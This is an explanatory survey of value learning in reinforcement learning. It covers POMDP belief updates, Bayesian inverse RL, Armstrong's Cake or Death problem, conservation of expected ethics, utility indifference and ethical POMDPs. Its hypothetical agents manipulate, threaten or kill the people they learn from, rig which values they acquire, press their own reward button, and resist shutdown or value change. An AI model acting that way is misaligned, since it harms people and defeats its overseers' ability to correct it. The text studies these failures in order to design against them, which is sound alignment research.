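# Separating uncertainty about ethical facts from policy optimisation in reinforcement learning

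## Hidden ethical facts and the policies that depend on them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents (programs or robots) that act step by step and receive numerical rewards for the results. Usually the designers write a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. This works badly when the designers care about something they cannot specify precisely, such as an owner's wishes or the right thing to do in an emergency. In a body of research mostly from the past twenty years, the agent instead treats what is right or valuable as an unknown fact, holds a probability distribution over the possibilities, and uses that distribution to choose its behaviour. This separates uncertainty about values from the search for good behaviour, though the degree of separation varies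 a good deal between designs.

### States, policies and beliefs

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities T(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ under action a, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent always knows which state it is in. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The discounted return of a run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts for 8.1. The value of a policy is its expected discounted return, and an optimal policy has the highest value from every starting state.

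Suppose a household robot is clearing a hallway and finds a cardboard box. To the owner, the box is either clutter or a keepsake. The reward is 2 for throwing out clutter, −10 for throwing out a keepsake, and 0 for leaving the box in place in either case. The robot's cameras show the hallway clearly, but they don't show how the owner regards the box, and the reward for throwing it out depends on that.

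A model with a hidden state of this kind is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It adds to the MDP a set of observations and the probability O(s′, a, o) of making observation o when action a has led to state s′. Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over the states, and revises it by Bayes's rule after each step:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

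The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state. The factor in front weights each state by how likely the observation would be in that state, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that the box is a keepsake, then notices that someone has dusted it. People dust keepsakes with probability 0.6, say, and clutter with probability 0.1. The two products are 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the probability of a keepsake rises to 0.12 / 0.20, or 0.6.

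Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, divide a POMDP agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which turns the belief into an action. The policy needs only the belief because, when computed correctly, it contains everything in the agent's history that bears on what to do next. They also explain that the agent should keep the whole distribution instead of only its likeliest state, because an agent that ignores its own uncertainty cannot tell when to stop and look at a map. The robot deciding what to do with the box also needs the whole distribution. Before it notices the dusting, clutter is four times as likely as a keepsake, yet throwing the box out has an expected reward of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, which is worse than leaving it alone.

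### What makes a fact an ethical one

Whether the box is a keepsake is an ordinary fact about a person, but the way the robot uses it makes it an ethical fact. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, defines a moral fact as "a fact that the agent has been programmed to consider relevant to its morality", and "ethical fact" has the same meaning here. He takes no position on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and he uses "morality", "motivations", "preferences" and "values" interchangeably. If programmers build a robot to treat its owner's spoken answer as decisive, that answer is an ethical fact for the robot, even if the owner is a poor judge.

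The unknown in these designs is usually a whole function, the ethical utility function, which scores outcomes as the designers want them scored. The agent has only a list of candidates for it. Armstrong writes C(u) for the statement that candidate u is correct, and P(C(u) | w) for its probability in a possible world w. He notes that a moral realist would rather write a probability for u itself, but he avoids this because an agent could have any motivational structure, whatever the true morality turned out to be. The probability therefore describes how the agent works, and it may stay strictly between 0 and 1 even after the agent has gathered all the morally relevant information. This definition lets engineers proceed without settling any metaethics, but it does not ensure that the fact they choose is a suitable ethical standard.

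Learning ethical facts differs from learning physical ones, such as where the walls are, because an agent already has some values while it acquires others. Armstrong points out that its existing values can affect how willing it is to learn and how hard it tries to influence what it learns. He built his thought experiment Cake or Death around this difference.

### Three meanings of separation

A design can represent ethical uncertainty separately from the choice of policy by giving the unknown value its own variable and probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) does this by placing the ethical utility function in the hidden state of a POMDP. One argument for this separation is that knowledge of values remains useful when the environment changes. If the hallway changes, a robot that knows what its owner treasures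 can work out a new policy, whereas a robot that has only memorised movements must start again.

Another way to separate learning from optimisation is a two-stage method, which first infers the reward function and then optimises a policy for it. A joint method instead plans over beliefs, so the agent chooses what to find out and what to do in one calculation. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) observe in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that learning a reward function and optimising for it are typically different processes at different stages, but they study agents that do both at once.

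The remaining meaning concerns the agent's influence over what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the reward function, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but cannot change it. Unriggability is a weaker condition, which requires only that the agent's choice of policy not change the expected outcome of the learning. Asking the owner about the box meets both conditions if she answers truthfully. Her answer will move the probability of a keepsake from 0.2 to either 1 or 0, but the average over the two answers, 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0, is still 0.2. If the programmers instead told the robot to accept a verdict from anyone in the house, and the robot knows that the teenage son would throw everything away, the process is riggable because the robot can settle the question by choosing whom to ask.

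A method can have some of these properties without the others. A robot that directly copies recorded movements has no representation of values, but nothing it does can alter the recordings. An ethical POMDP represents the unknown value separately, and the agent cannot influence that value if it is fixed and the model of the observations is correct, but the planning is still joint. A two-stage method that runs in repeated rounds has a clear order within each round, but the policy from one round may affect the evidence used in the next.

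### When the average reward is enough

The first stage of a two-stage method infers a distribution over reward functions, but an ordinary planner needs a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir showed which one to use in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007).

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Usually, several reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir give an example of a four-state MDP in which at least three quite different reward functions explain why an expert keeps returning to the same place. Ramachandran and Amir therefore compute a probability distribution over reward functions. Each candidate R has a prior probability, and the likelihood under R that the expert takes action a in state s is proportional to exp(α Q*(s, a, R)). Here Q* is the best return available after that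 action if R is the true reward function, and α expresses how far the learner trusts the expert to choose well. Bayes's rule combines the prior and the likelihoods into a posterior.

To see which single reward function the planner should receive, fix a policy π and a starting state s, and let reward depend only on the state, as they do. The expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards of all the states:

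V(π, R) = w(π) · R

The vector w(π) lists how often the policy can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted. (In matrix form it is a row of (I − γTπ)⁻¹, where Tπ holds the transition probabilities under π.) The visits depend on the policy and on how the world moves. They do not depend on R. Now average over the candidates:

E[V(π, R)] = E[w(π) · R] = w(π) · E[R]

The right-hand side is the return of π under the average reward function, and the equation holds for every policy. So the policy with the highest average return across the candidates is also the best policy for the average reward function, and a planner built for a single known reward function can find it. The robot in the hallway can replace its two hypotheses with one reward of −0.4 for throwing the box out, and leave the box.

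The resulting policy may not be the best one under any single hypothesis. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and only the person knows θ. If θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, each specialised batch has an expected value of 45 and the mixed batch has a value of 50. The robot should therefore make the mixed batch, even though one of the specialised batches would be worth 90 under either value of θ.

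Ramachandran and Amir define a policy's loss as its shortfall from the best policy for the true reward function. They claim that the best policy for the average reward minimises the expected loss for every way of combining shortfalls across states (every p-norm). Their proof works for any single starting state and for the plain sum over states, which is all that planning for expected return needs. For other norms, such as the root of the summed squares, the expected loss is no longer linear in the rewards and the claim can fail.

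Two assumptions matter more: the transition probabilities must be known and the same under every candidate, and the candidates must share a scale. If owners who treasure a box also tend to lock it away, the visits depend on the hidden value and the factoring above is no longer valid. The scale matters because doubling all the rewards under the clutter hypothesis would not change what a robot should do if it were sure of that hypothesis, but it raises the average for throwing the box out to 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so the uncertain robot now throws the box out. A common scale may be a tolerable idealisation for an owner's tastes, but it is a demanding assumption for rival moral theories.

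### When evidence can still arrive

So far, we have assumed that the robot can learn nothing more before it acts. Now suppose it has a third action, asking the owner, which reduces its reward by 0.5. She answers truthfully, and the robot throws the box out if she calls it clutter and leaves it otherwise. Before subtracting the 0.5, this plan has an expected reward of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, compared with 0 for the best the robot can do without asking. The difference of 1.6 is the value of information, the gain in expected reward from learning something before acting. Since this exceeds 0.5, the robot should ask, for a net gain of 1.1.

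A planner that receives only the average reward function will never ask the owner, because under that function asking has a reward of −0.5 and discarding the box afterwards still has a reward of −0.4, whatever the owner replied. The derivation fails once the policy can respond to evidence about R, because the visits w then vary with R and the expectation of the product no longer equals the product of the expectations. In the hallway, the robot discards the box exactly when discarding is good, so the true average of visits times reward is 1.6. Multiplying the average number of discards, 0.8, by the average reward, −0.4, gives −0.32.

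After its last observation, the robot should again maximise mean reward, now averaged over its updated belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for a robot that first learns alongside a person and then works alone. Their supplies example shows how much the learning phase can add. Let θ be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A robot that acts at once makes 50 of each item, for an expected reward of 50. Suppose instead that it first watches the person make two items, and that she makes two staples if θ is below one third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and one of each otherwise. If the robot sees two staples, its mean for θ falls to one sixth, and making 90 staples has an expected reward of 75. By symmetry, two paperclips also lead to 75, while one of each leaves the expected reward at 50. The three outcomes are equally likely, so the expected reward before the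 demonstration is about 66.7. Knowing θ exactly would raise it only to about 67.8, so one coarse demonstration provides nearly all the benefit of full information.

In the general account by Kaelbling and colleagues, the value of any fixed plan is a straight line (or a flat plane) when plotted against the belief, and the agent can pick whichever plan is highest at its present belief. The upper edge of these lines sags in the middle, where the agent is least certain, and information is valuable because it moves the agent towards the raised ends. Information that carries no penalty never lowers the expected return in this model, since the agent could always ignore it. If asking carries a penalty of 0.5, the hallway robot should ask whenever the probability of a keepsake lies between 0.05 and 0.75, and act without asking outside that range. A POMDP needs no special category for questions, because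 its planner compares asking, waiting and throwing things out using the same calculation. The drawback is the computation required, since the planner must find a good action for each of infinitely many possible beliefs.

The same reasoning applies to current AI assistants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce responses that people rate highly. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that this training discourages the model from asking clarifying questions when the ratings cover single responses. If each response is scored alone, a question gets no credit for how the user's answer could improve later responses.

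## Cake or Death and the first value-learning agents, 2011–2015

The hallway robot asks about the box because its planner scores each plan by what the robot will know when it acts. An agent that scores plans differently can choose not to ask, even when asking carries no penalty. Armstrong used Cake or Death to show how this happens in the value-learning agents that researchers had begun to describe a few years earlier.

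### From a reward signal to a pool of utility functions

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) started from the statistician I. J. Good's prediction that machines far more intelligent than people would repeatedly improve themselves, after which the fate of human values would depend on the machines' goals. He objected that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, a goal people do not share. Suppose the owner trains the hallway robot by pressing a button whenever she is pleased with it. For a reward maximiser, a tidy hallway matters only as a way of getting the button pressed. A sufficiently capable robot might find it easier to press the button itself, or to threaten the owner until she pressed it.

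The objection applies to agents whose goal is to maximise the reward signal. A planner that calculates a hallway's value from a known reward function, as the robot did with its 2 and −10, gains nothing from the button. But its designers must already know the reward function, and Dewey wanted an agent that could start without one. This agent, which he called a value learner, can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function if its designers tell it what counts as evidence about it.

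A value learner has a pool of possible utility functions and assigns a probability to each. *Value learning*, a reference page on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate took place, compares the design to AIXI. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, and no real computer could run it. According to *Value learners and wireheading*, a later post on the forum, a value learner chooses an action by considering every possible interaction history, which is a complete record of its actions and observations. It weights each history by its probability given the action, and each utility function by its probability given that history.

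The post illustrates the last step with a drone that is delivering a sandwich and does not know whether the customer is at home or at work. Suppose a delivery to the right place is worth 1, a delivery to the wrong place is worth 0, and finding out where the customer is takes a small deduction from the score. Dewey's agent judges each history by the weights that hold at its end, so finding out and then delivering correctly scores 1 minus the deduction, and the drone chooses to check. If it judged the plan by its present, evenly divided values instead, a delivery to either place would score 0.5, and checking would only lower the score.

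Real agents would have to approximate this calculation, and the post argues that approximation creates another problem. An agent that looks only N steps ahead plans for one particular moment. If its horizon kept moving forward, its later self would plan for a different moment, so the agent has a reason to modify itself to look N − 1 steps ahead at the next step, then N − 2 at the step after that.

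### The decision rule, term by term

Armstrong writes a similar rule with possible worlds in place of interaction histories. The agent chooses the action a with the highest score:

score(a) = Σ P(w | e, a) × V(w), summed over all worlds w

V(w) = Σ u(w) × P(C(u) | w), summed over all candidate utility functions u

Here e is the evidence the agent has already seen, and P(w | e, a) is the probability that the agent is in world w given that evidence and action a. The score that candidate u gives that world is u(w). The last factor, the probability that u is correct in that world, contains all the designers' decisions about how the agent learns values. Armstrong first worked through the problem in the forum post *Cake, or death!*, where he gives the example of an agent that is 99% certain that murder is bad in a world where every programmer it asks says so.

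Most of these terms are hard to specify. In a note for the wiki of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dewey listed the open problems: how to represent all the worlds and all the utility functions, whether "correct" should mean true or merely believed by people, how to set P(C(u) | w), and how to add up utility functions that may not share a scale. He considered the prediction P(w | e, a) to be mostly the classic problem of AI, but complicated because a world includes the agent's own future actions, which the agent must therefore predict.

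A reader of the note remarked that V(w) depends only on w, so the whole construction is one utility function written in a complicated way. *Value learners and wireheading* makes the same point about Dewey's original. The rule therefore separates values from predictions in its notation, but the agent plans with both together. The form of the rule also doesn't stop the agent from steering towards worlds in which P(C(u) | w) favours a utility function that is easy to satisfy. According to the post, Dewey observed that an agent cannot deliberately raise the probability of one utility function if the distribution over them is well behaved. Armstrong's examples test what "well behaved" has to mean.

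### An agent that judges its future by its present values

The name "Cake or Death" comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard about how bad the Church of England would be at extremism. Armstrong took it up during a discussion of value learning at the Future of Humanity Institute, and *Cake, or death!* was online by October 2012. In the thought experiment, an agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. One candidate utility function gives 1 for each cake and the other gives 1 for each death, and the agent considers them equally likely to be correct. It can ask its programmer, without penalty, which is correct, and the answer will settle the question.

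If the agent does not ask, it causes three deaths, because their expected worth is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, compared with 0.5 for a cake. If it asks, it will do whatever the programmer recommends. The score for asking depends on which values the agent uses to judge what it will do afterwards.

| World | What the agent does | Score by its present values | Score by its values in that world |
|---|---|---|---|
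| It asks and hears "cake" | Bakes one cake | 0.5 | 1 |
| It asks and hears "death" | Causes three deaths | 1.5 | 3 |
| It does not ask | Causes three deaths | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The two answers are equally likely. If the agent judges asking by its present values, the expected score is (0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1, which is less than 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it uses the values it will hold in each world, the expected score is (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, so it asks.

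Armstrong reports that a common version of the rule makes the mistake of replacing P(C(u) | w) with P(C(u) | e, a), the probability that u is correct given the evidence and the action. This assigns the same 0.5 to each candidate in all three worlds, including those in which the agent has just heard the answer. An agent using this version resists learning in general, because its future self will act on values that the agent does not yet hold. Armstrong calls this the naive Cake or Death problem and warns that the error is easy to make in a less transparent model.

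He also complains that Dewey's paper mixes the two versions of the formula, since it does not distinguish between worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. This does not affect the result here, because the agent hears the programmer's answer, and each answer belongs to a different history. Dewey's agent would score asking at 2, as would the POMDP that Abel and colleagues later applied to the problem.

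### Foreseeing the answer

The corrected rule still fails if the agent can predict what the programmer will say. Suppose it has worked out that the answer would be "cake". Asking then leads to one cake and a score of 1. If it does not ask, its values remain evenly divided and three deaths still score 1.5, so it avoids the question and causes the deaths.

The agent does not need to be certain of the answer to avoid asking. If p is the probability of hearing "cake", the expected score from asking is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 2p. That is less than 1.5 whenever p is above 0.75, so an agent that is 80% sure it will hear "cake" prefers not to ask.

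When the likely answer is convenient, the agent has the opposite motive and wants to ask. Suppose it can make three cakes or cause one death and again expects to hear "cake". Asking scores 3 and not asking scores 1.5, so the agent would give up anything worth less than 1.5 to get the answer. Armstrong notes that the sacrifice could include serious harm to people. He calls the general phenomenon motivated value selection, because the agent's existing values partly determine which values it will acquire. Hibbard (2014) treats it as a case of a broader inconsistency between an agent's utility function and the definition of that function.

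An agent with a good model of the people it learns from would have many ways to steer what it learns. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or ask leading questions. One of Armstrong's examples uses the trolley problem, in which people judge whether to divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of several. They tend to react differently when the same rescue requires pushing someone in front of the train. If the agent generalises from simple examples, it can present whichever case leads it to the rule it prefers. In extreme cases, it could threaten the respondents, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

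### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong's remedy copies a property of ordinary Bayesian belief. Let h be a hypothesis and let the agent expect to observe either o or its opposite, not-o. Its average probability for h after the observation is

P(h | o) × P(o) + P(h | not-o) × P(not-o) = P(h and o) + P(h and not-o) = P(h)

The two products are the probabilities of h occurring with and without o, so they sum to the probability of h. The agent may expect to change its mind, but not in a particular direction. Van Fraassen's reflection principle is a similar idea in philosophy, which holds that someone who knows what their future probabilities will be should adopt them now.

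In the hallway, the robot had a one-in-five chance of finding signs of dusting. Finding them raised the probability of a keepsake from 0.2 to 0.6, and finding none would have lowered it to 0.1. The expected probability was therefore 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, the same as before the robot looked. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

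Armstrong requires the same of values. For every candidate u and every action a,

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

where E takes the average over what the agent might learn after the action. He calls this conservation of expected ethics. It allows the agent to ask a question that will move its probability for cake from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, so long as it considers the two results equally likely. An agent that knows the programmer would say "cake" violates the condition if its values stay evenly divided when it keeps quiet. To satisfy it, the agent must already value only cake. Three deaths then score 0, a cake scores 1 whether or not the agent asks, and it has nothing to gain from silence.

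The condition also fixes the cases in between. If the agent expects the answer "cake" with probability p, it must also assign probability p to cake being right when it doesn't ask. Its best score without asking is then either p, for a cake, or 3(1 − p), for three deaths. Asking scores 3 − 2p, which is never lower than either. At p = 0.8, asking scores 1.4 and not asking scores 0.8. The agent now asks only because the answer will help it decide.

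### What counts as a world

Bayes's rule already conserves expected evidence, so a Bayesian agent may not seem to need this extra condition. One reader of *Cake, or death!* made a similar objection, arguing that if the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", it has enough evidence to conclude that it is in the world where cake is right. The reply was that an agent that does not ask is in a third world, where the programmer says nothing, separate from the two worlds where the programmer answers.

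Armstrong's worlds contain only what actually happens, but the reader had taken a world to specify what would happen under every strategy the agent might adopt. Under the reader's definition, the sophisticated problem seems to go away. In one world the programmer would say "cake" if asked, and in another he would say "death". An agent that foresees "cake" is in the "cake" world whether it asks or not, so not asking doesn't put it in a third, undecided world. In Armstrong's version, the agent's values depend on a remark that it can prevent.

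The dispute is about which fact the designers let determine the agent's values. In *Conservation of expected moral evidence, clarified*, a post from 2014, Armstrong describes a child who wants to steal a cookie. The child strongly suspects that its parents would forbid it, so it takes the cookie without asking. Armstrong gives the child a value of 0 for not stealing, 1 for stealing without having heard a prohibition, and −1 for stealing after hearing one. A Bayesian agent with those values would behave as the child does. The axioms of probability do not rule out such values, just as they do not rule out an agent that thinks stealing is wrong only if the Milky Way contains an even number of pulsars. Armstrong objects that values should not depend on such facts.

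Bayesian conservation applies to facts that the agent's decisions do not affect. A person cannot expect to change their estimate of how many pulsars the galaxy contained last year, but can easily change the probability of what they themselves will do in the next ten seconds. Armstrong wants the agent to treat its morality like the number of pulsars. His condition holds automatically if the ethical fact is fixed independently of the agent, but designers have to impose it when the fact is an event that the agent can bring about. Several readers doubted that the cookie was a good example, since parents usually punish open disobedience more severely than a convenient failure to ask, and Armstrong granted that it was imperfect.

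Designers might still choose an event as the ethical fact because events are easier to specify. One participant in the discussion of *Proper value learning through indifference*, another of Armstrong's posts from 2014, argued that a "true utility function" is a safe target only if the agent believes its actions cannot affect that function. Defining such a function safely would require very advanced knowledge. It is much easier for an immature system to refer to an input field that the programmers control, but the agent's actions can affect that field.

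### Statements that mix fact and value

Conservation of expected ethics constrains what the agent can learn about cake and death separately, but Armstrong found that an agent satisfying it might still avoid statements that combine a value with an ordinary fact. Suppose the agent can make three of one but only one of the other, and will find out which is which before it chooses. It still considers cake and death equally likely to be right. If it hears nothing about morality, it makes whichever one it can make three of, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

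Now suppose a reliable source tells the agent that "the moral value is the hard one". Once the agent learns which option is hard, it will know that this option is also the right one and will produce one unit of it. Its expected utility has fallen to 1, so it had an incentive to avoid hearing the statement. An agent that expected to hear that the easy option was right would instead have a strong incentive to ask.

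The condition does not block this, because the statement favours neither candidate. Cake is as likely to be hard as death is, so the probability that cake is right remains 0.5 on average whether or not the agent listens. The statement does change the probability conditional on which option is easy. If death is the easy option, the statement reduces the probability that death is right from 0.5 to 0.

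Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition to cover every fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

The agent that expects to hear that the hard option is right knows that, given that death is easy, asking would leave death with a probability of 0. The equation then requires death to have a probability of 0 given the same fact if the agent does not ask. The agent will bake the single cake whether or not it asks, with an expected utility of 1, so it gains nothing by avoiding the statement. As far as Armstrong knew, no version of this equation had appeared before. The original condition is the special case in which h is a statement that is always true.

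| Version of the problem | Why the agent avoids learning | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | It judges future acts by present values | Using P(C(u) \| w), the probability in each world |
| Sophisticated | It foresees an answer that would make its values harder to satisfy | Conservation of expected ethics |
| Mixed statements | It foresees a link between what is right and what is hard | The conditional form |

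Armstrong had first published the mixed problem, with different numbers, in *Value learning: ultra-sophisticated Cake or Death* (2014). There the agent has one attempt at either a cake or a death. The easy task always succeeds, and the hard one succeeds with probability 0.1. Without further information, the agent's expected utility is 0.275. If it overhears that the true morality is the hard task, that falls to at most 0.1. Armstrong concluded that the agent would prefer to have manipulated or even murdered the speaker.

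Some readers resisted the conclusion because an agent normally has no reason to avoid bad news. If an action is worth either 0.1 or 1, and a trusted person reports that it is worth 0.1, an ordinary Bayesian agent would have gained nothing by avoiding the report. Another reader thought that a confident prediction of disapproval should already count as moral evidence. Armstrong agreed that agents ought to work this way, but replied that being told something differs from knowing that one would be told it, and that an agent whose values respond only to being told will exploit the difference unless its designers prevent it. The readers were right about an agent investigating a fixed fact, but Armstrong was describing an agent whose values change when particular events occur.

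### Doubts about the conditions

An agent that follows both the decision rule and the conditional form does not avoid information it can get without giving anything up. It seeks information about its values only when that would improve its decisions, so it has no separate incentive to learn them. Armstrong thought designers might want to add one, at least early in the agent's development. But this would also give the agent a reason to avoid some information. If it were rewarded for being certain of its values, it might avoid a person who was likely to contradict its previous teachers, because the conversation would make it less certain.

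A greater difficulty was that Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that satisfied the conditional form. He considered starting with rough probabilities for the candidates and the facts, then adjusting them until the equations held, but he was unsure whether this would work in general or would be vulnerable to extreme values. He also suspected that the condition was too strong to be useful, in which case designers would have to restrict the facts h. His 2014 version had restricted them to events independent of the actions under comparison. He felt that this version was sufficient but did not much trust that feeling, because the earlier, weaker condition had also felt sufficient.

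The unconditional form of the condition can also be too weak. Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, imagines an agent that learns from people's answers and considers two utility functions equally likely. It could build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other, or one that predicts each person's answer and rewires them to give the opposite. Neither robot changes the average probability of either function, so the condition permits both. The conditional form would exclude them if h could be a fact such as "people would have said 'cake' if left alone", since rewiring alters how likely cake is to be right given that fact. But the agent would then need to represent what people would have said without interference, which is much harder to specify than what they did say. Later research on riggable learning returns to this problem. A commenter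 on the post said that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already described roughly the same condition under the name Weak Desire Reflection.

### Indifference to value change

Given these doubts, the 2015 paper turns to an agent that has one utility function at a time, rather than assigning probabilities to several candidates. The agent changes its utility function when it receives a signal that its program recognises. Armstrong tries to ensure that the agent neither welcomes nor resists the change.

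The method extends Armstrong's 2010 proposal for an off button. An ordinary agent would try to take control of such a button, because a shutdown would stop it from achieving its goals. Armstrong sends the shutdown signal through a random process that could block it, and resets the agent's utility so that a world in which the signal gets through has the same utility as the matching world in which it does not. The agent then has no reason to interfere with the button. It also keeps its accurate beliefs, which avoids the unpredictable effects that might follow from making it believe that nobody will ever press the button.

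For a change of values, let u be the present utility function and v the next one. Before the change the agent maximises U = u + C, where C is a constant left over from earlier changes. When the signal arrives, U becomes

U = v − E(v | u → v) + E(u | u → u) + C

E(v | u → v) is how much v the agent expects to achieve after the change, and subtracting it cancels any expected benefit from acquiring a utility function that is easy to satisfy. E(u | u → u) is how much u the agent would have expected to achieve without the change, and it compensates the agent for what it gives up. To make this second expectation meaningful, the signal again passes through a process with a tiny chance of permanently blocking the change. The formula also requires that the agent can produce only bounded amounts of utility.

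*Proper value learning through indifference* explains the compensation with the example of a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks that money for Oxfam does a tenth as much good. Someone who wants her £10 to go to Oxfam can compensate her by giving £9 to the Against Malaria Foundation. By her standards, her £10 to Oxfam does as much good as £1 to the Against Malaria Foundation, so the total is unchanged and she has no reason to object. The agent's designers can compensate it directly in utility, but they must be careful with the units. An early draft of the formula measured both expectations by the old utility function, so an agent whose new function was the old one minus 10 would lose 10 by changing, even though it would behave the same way. Measuring the subtracted term by the new function removes the penalty.

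In Cake or Death, the agent's present utility function is the evenly divided one, and the agent expects 1.5 if that function never changes. If it asks and hears "cake", it expects 1 from baking a cake, and the formula gives 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5. If it hears "death", the formula gives 3 − 3 + 1.5 = 1.5. Not asking also scores 1.5, so the agent has no motive to avoid the question, whatever answer it foresees. After the change, no action can affect the added terms, so an agent that has heard "cake" bakes one. In an update to the post, Armstrong wrote that Paul Christiano, another researcher, had convinced him that the method also solved the problem of mixed statements. He remained unsure in what order the agent should update when one piece of information bears on both facts and values.

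According to the theorem in the 2015 paper, the agent acts only to maximise u before the transition and only to maximise v afterwards, and gains no utility by blocking or encouraging the change. If it could arrange to acquire another function instead of v without losing any u, it would be indifferent between the two. It always plans as though its current utility function were permanent.

Such planning can fail when the agent's utility function is going to change. Suppose the agent can gain 5 units of u now or 6 later, but by then it will care only about v. It waits, because it plans as if it will still care about u and collect the 6. When the opportunity arrives, it no longer cares about u and collects nothing.

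Armstrong also accepts that the agent would sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain in what it values now. If the hallway robot cared only about tidiness but were about to start caring about keepsakes, it would destroy every keepsake in the house to make the hallway slightly tidier. He considers this a consequence of indifference and not a flaw in the formula, though he concedes that it may be undesirable. A companion paper on corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction, added that the agent might not preserve the machinery that updates its values and might create other agents without it.

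Indifference also removes the motive to learn. When the answer is uncertain, the corrected decision rule scores asking at 2 and not asking at 1.5, so an agent using it would accept a loss of up to 0.5 in utility to ask. The indifferent agent scores both at 1.5 and would accept no loss. Armstrong suggests adding a separate preference for learning, which would disturb the indifference by an amount that designers could calculate. One commenter on the 2014 post denied that the design was a form of value learning, since the agent merely lets someone force values into it, and worried that a saboteur could do the same. Armstrong replied that the agent would resist any change made outside the procedure specified in its program.

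The protection is therefore only as good as that procedure. The formula does not specify when the agent should change its utility function or which one to adopt next, so an agent with a poor criterion will make poor changes to its values. Armstrong thought that getting the agent to converge on values that are good for people was the much larger part of the problem.

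## Ethics as a hidden state of a decision process, 2016

Armstrong could say what conditions a well-behaved value learner should meet, but he did not know how to build one. The following year, Abel and colleagues proposed building one by putting the ethical utility function in the hidden state of a POMDP and using a standard planner to work out what the agent should do. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, had already treated a person's unobserved goals as the hidden state in a model of a computer assistant that watches the person work and chooses helpful actions.

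Abel and colleagues offered their design as an alternative to the rule-based systems then common in machine ethics. One system checks each instruction against a list of logical conditions and rejects it if obeying would violate a norm. Another, MedEthEx, learns from example cases how to rank medical duties. Designers must supply the norms or duties for both systems in advance, and neither system can choose an action sensibly while it is unsure what is ethical. POMDP planners are built to act under uncertainty, so Abel and colleagues asked whether one could treat ethics as another hidden variable.

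### One function, fixed but hidden

Each state in their model describes the ordinary situation and also specifies which ethical utility function is the true one. The agent knows the reward function R(s, a). But R takes the hidden state as an input, so the agent doesn't know how much reward a given action will earn. A policy π chooses each action in the light of everything observed so far, and its value at belief b is

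V(π, b) = Σₛ b(s) × V(π, s)

where V(π, s) is the expected return of the policy if s is the actual starting state. The planner therefore scores a whole plan once under each ethical possibility, by the standards of that possibility, and averages the scores afterwards.

Abel and colleagues claim two differences from Armstrong's rule. The first is that their agent's objective never changes. Armstrong's agent scores each world with a mixture of utility functions that depends on what happens in that world, so it scores a world in which nobody answers its question using undecided values. The POMDP agent keeps one table of rewards throughout, and learning changes only its belief about which row applies, so it cannot make its objective easier by avoiding information.

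The authors also claim that the agent cannot predict an answer about ethics without already believing it. In Armstrong's rule, the agent's model of the world can be inconsistent with its model of which utility function is correct, so it may predict the answer "cake" while still thinking cake and death are equally likely to be right. In the POMDP, the true utility function is a hidden fact that affects what the agent observes. If the companion always answers truthfully, the probability the agent assigns to hearing "cake" must equal the probability it assigns to cake being right.

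In Armstrong's notation, this is a special case of his rule in which each world w includes the ethical fact, so P(C(u) | w) is 1 for the true utility function and 0 for all the others. Armstrong had allowed that probability to stay between 0 and 1 even in a fully described world. The POMDP model always has a true utility function, so its agent can remain uncertain forever only if its observations never distinguish the candidates.

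The design represents ethics separately from policy. The candidate functions, the agent's prior beliefs about them and the way actions change the physical world are distinct inputs, and an engineer can revise one without changing the others. The agent still plans using all three together, so any change to the candidates or the prior may change the whole policy.

### The objection about reward signals

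The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning is a poor basis for an ethical agent because a sufficiently intelligent agent would tamper with its reward signal. His argument is close to Dewey's objection. Abel and colleagues reply that it does not apply to an agent that plans with a known reward function. They add that such an agent resembles the utility maximiser Bostrom suggested as a possible remedy.

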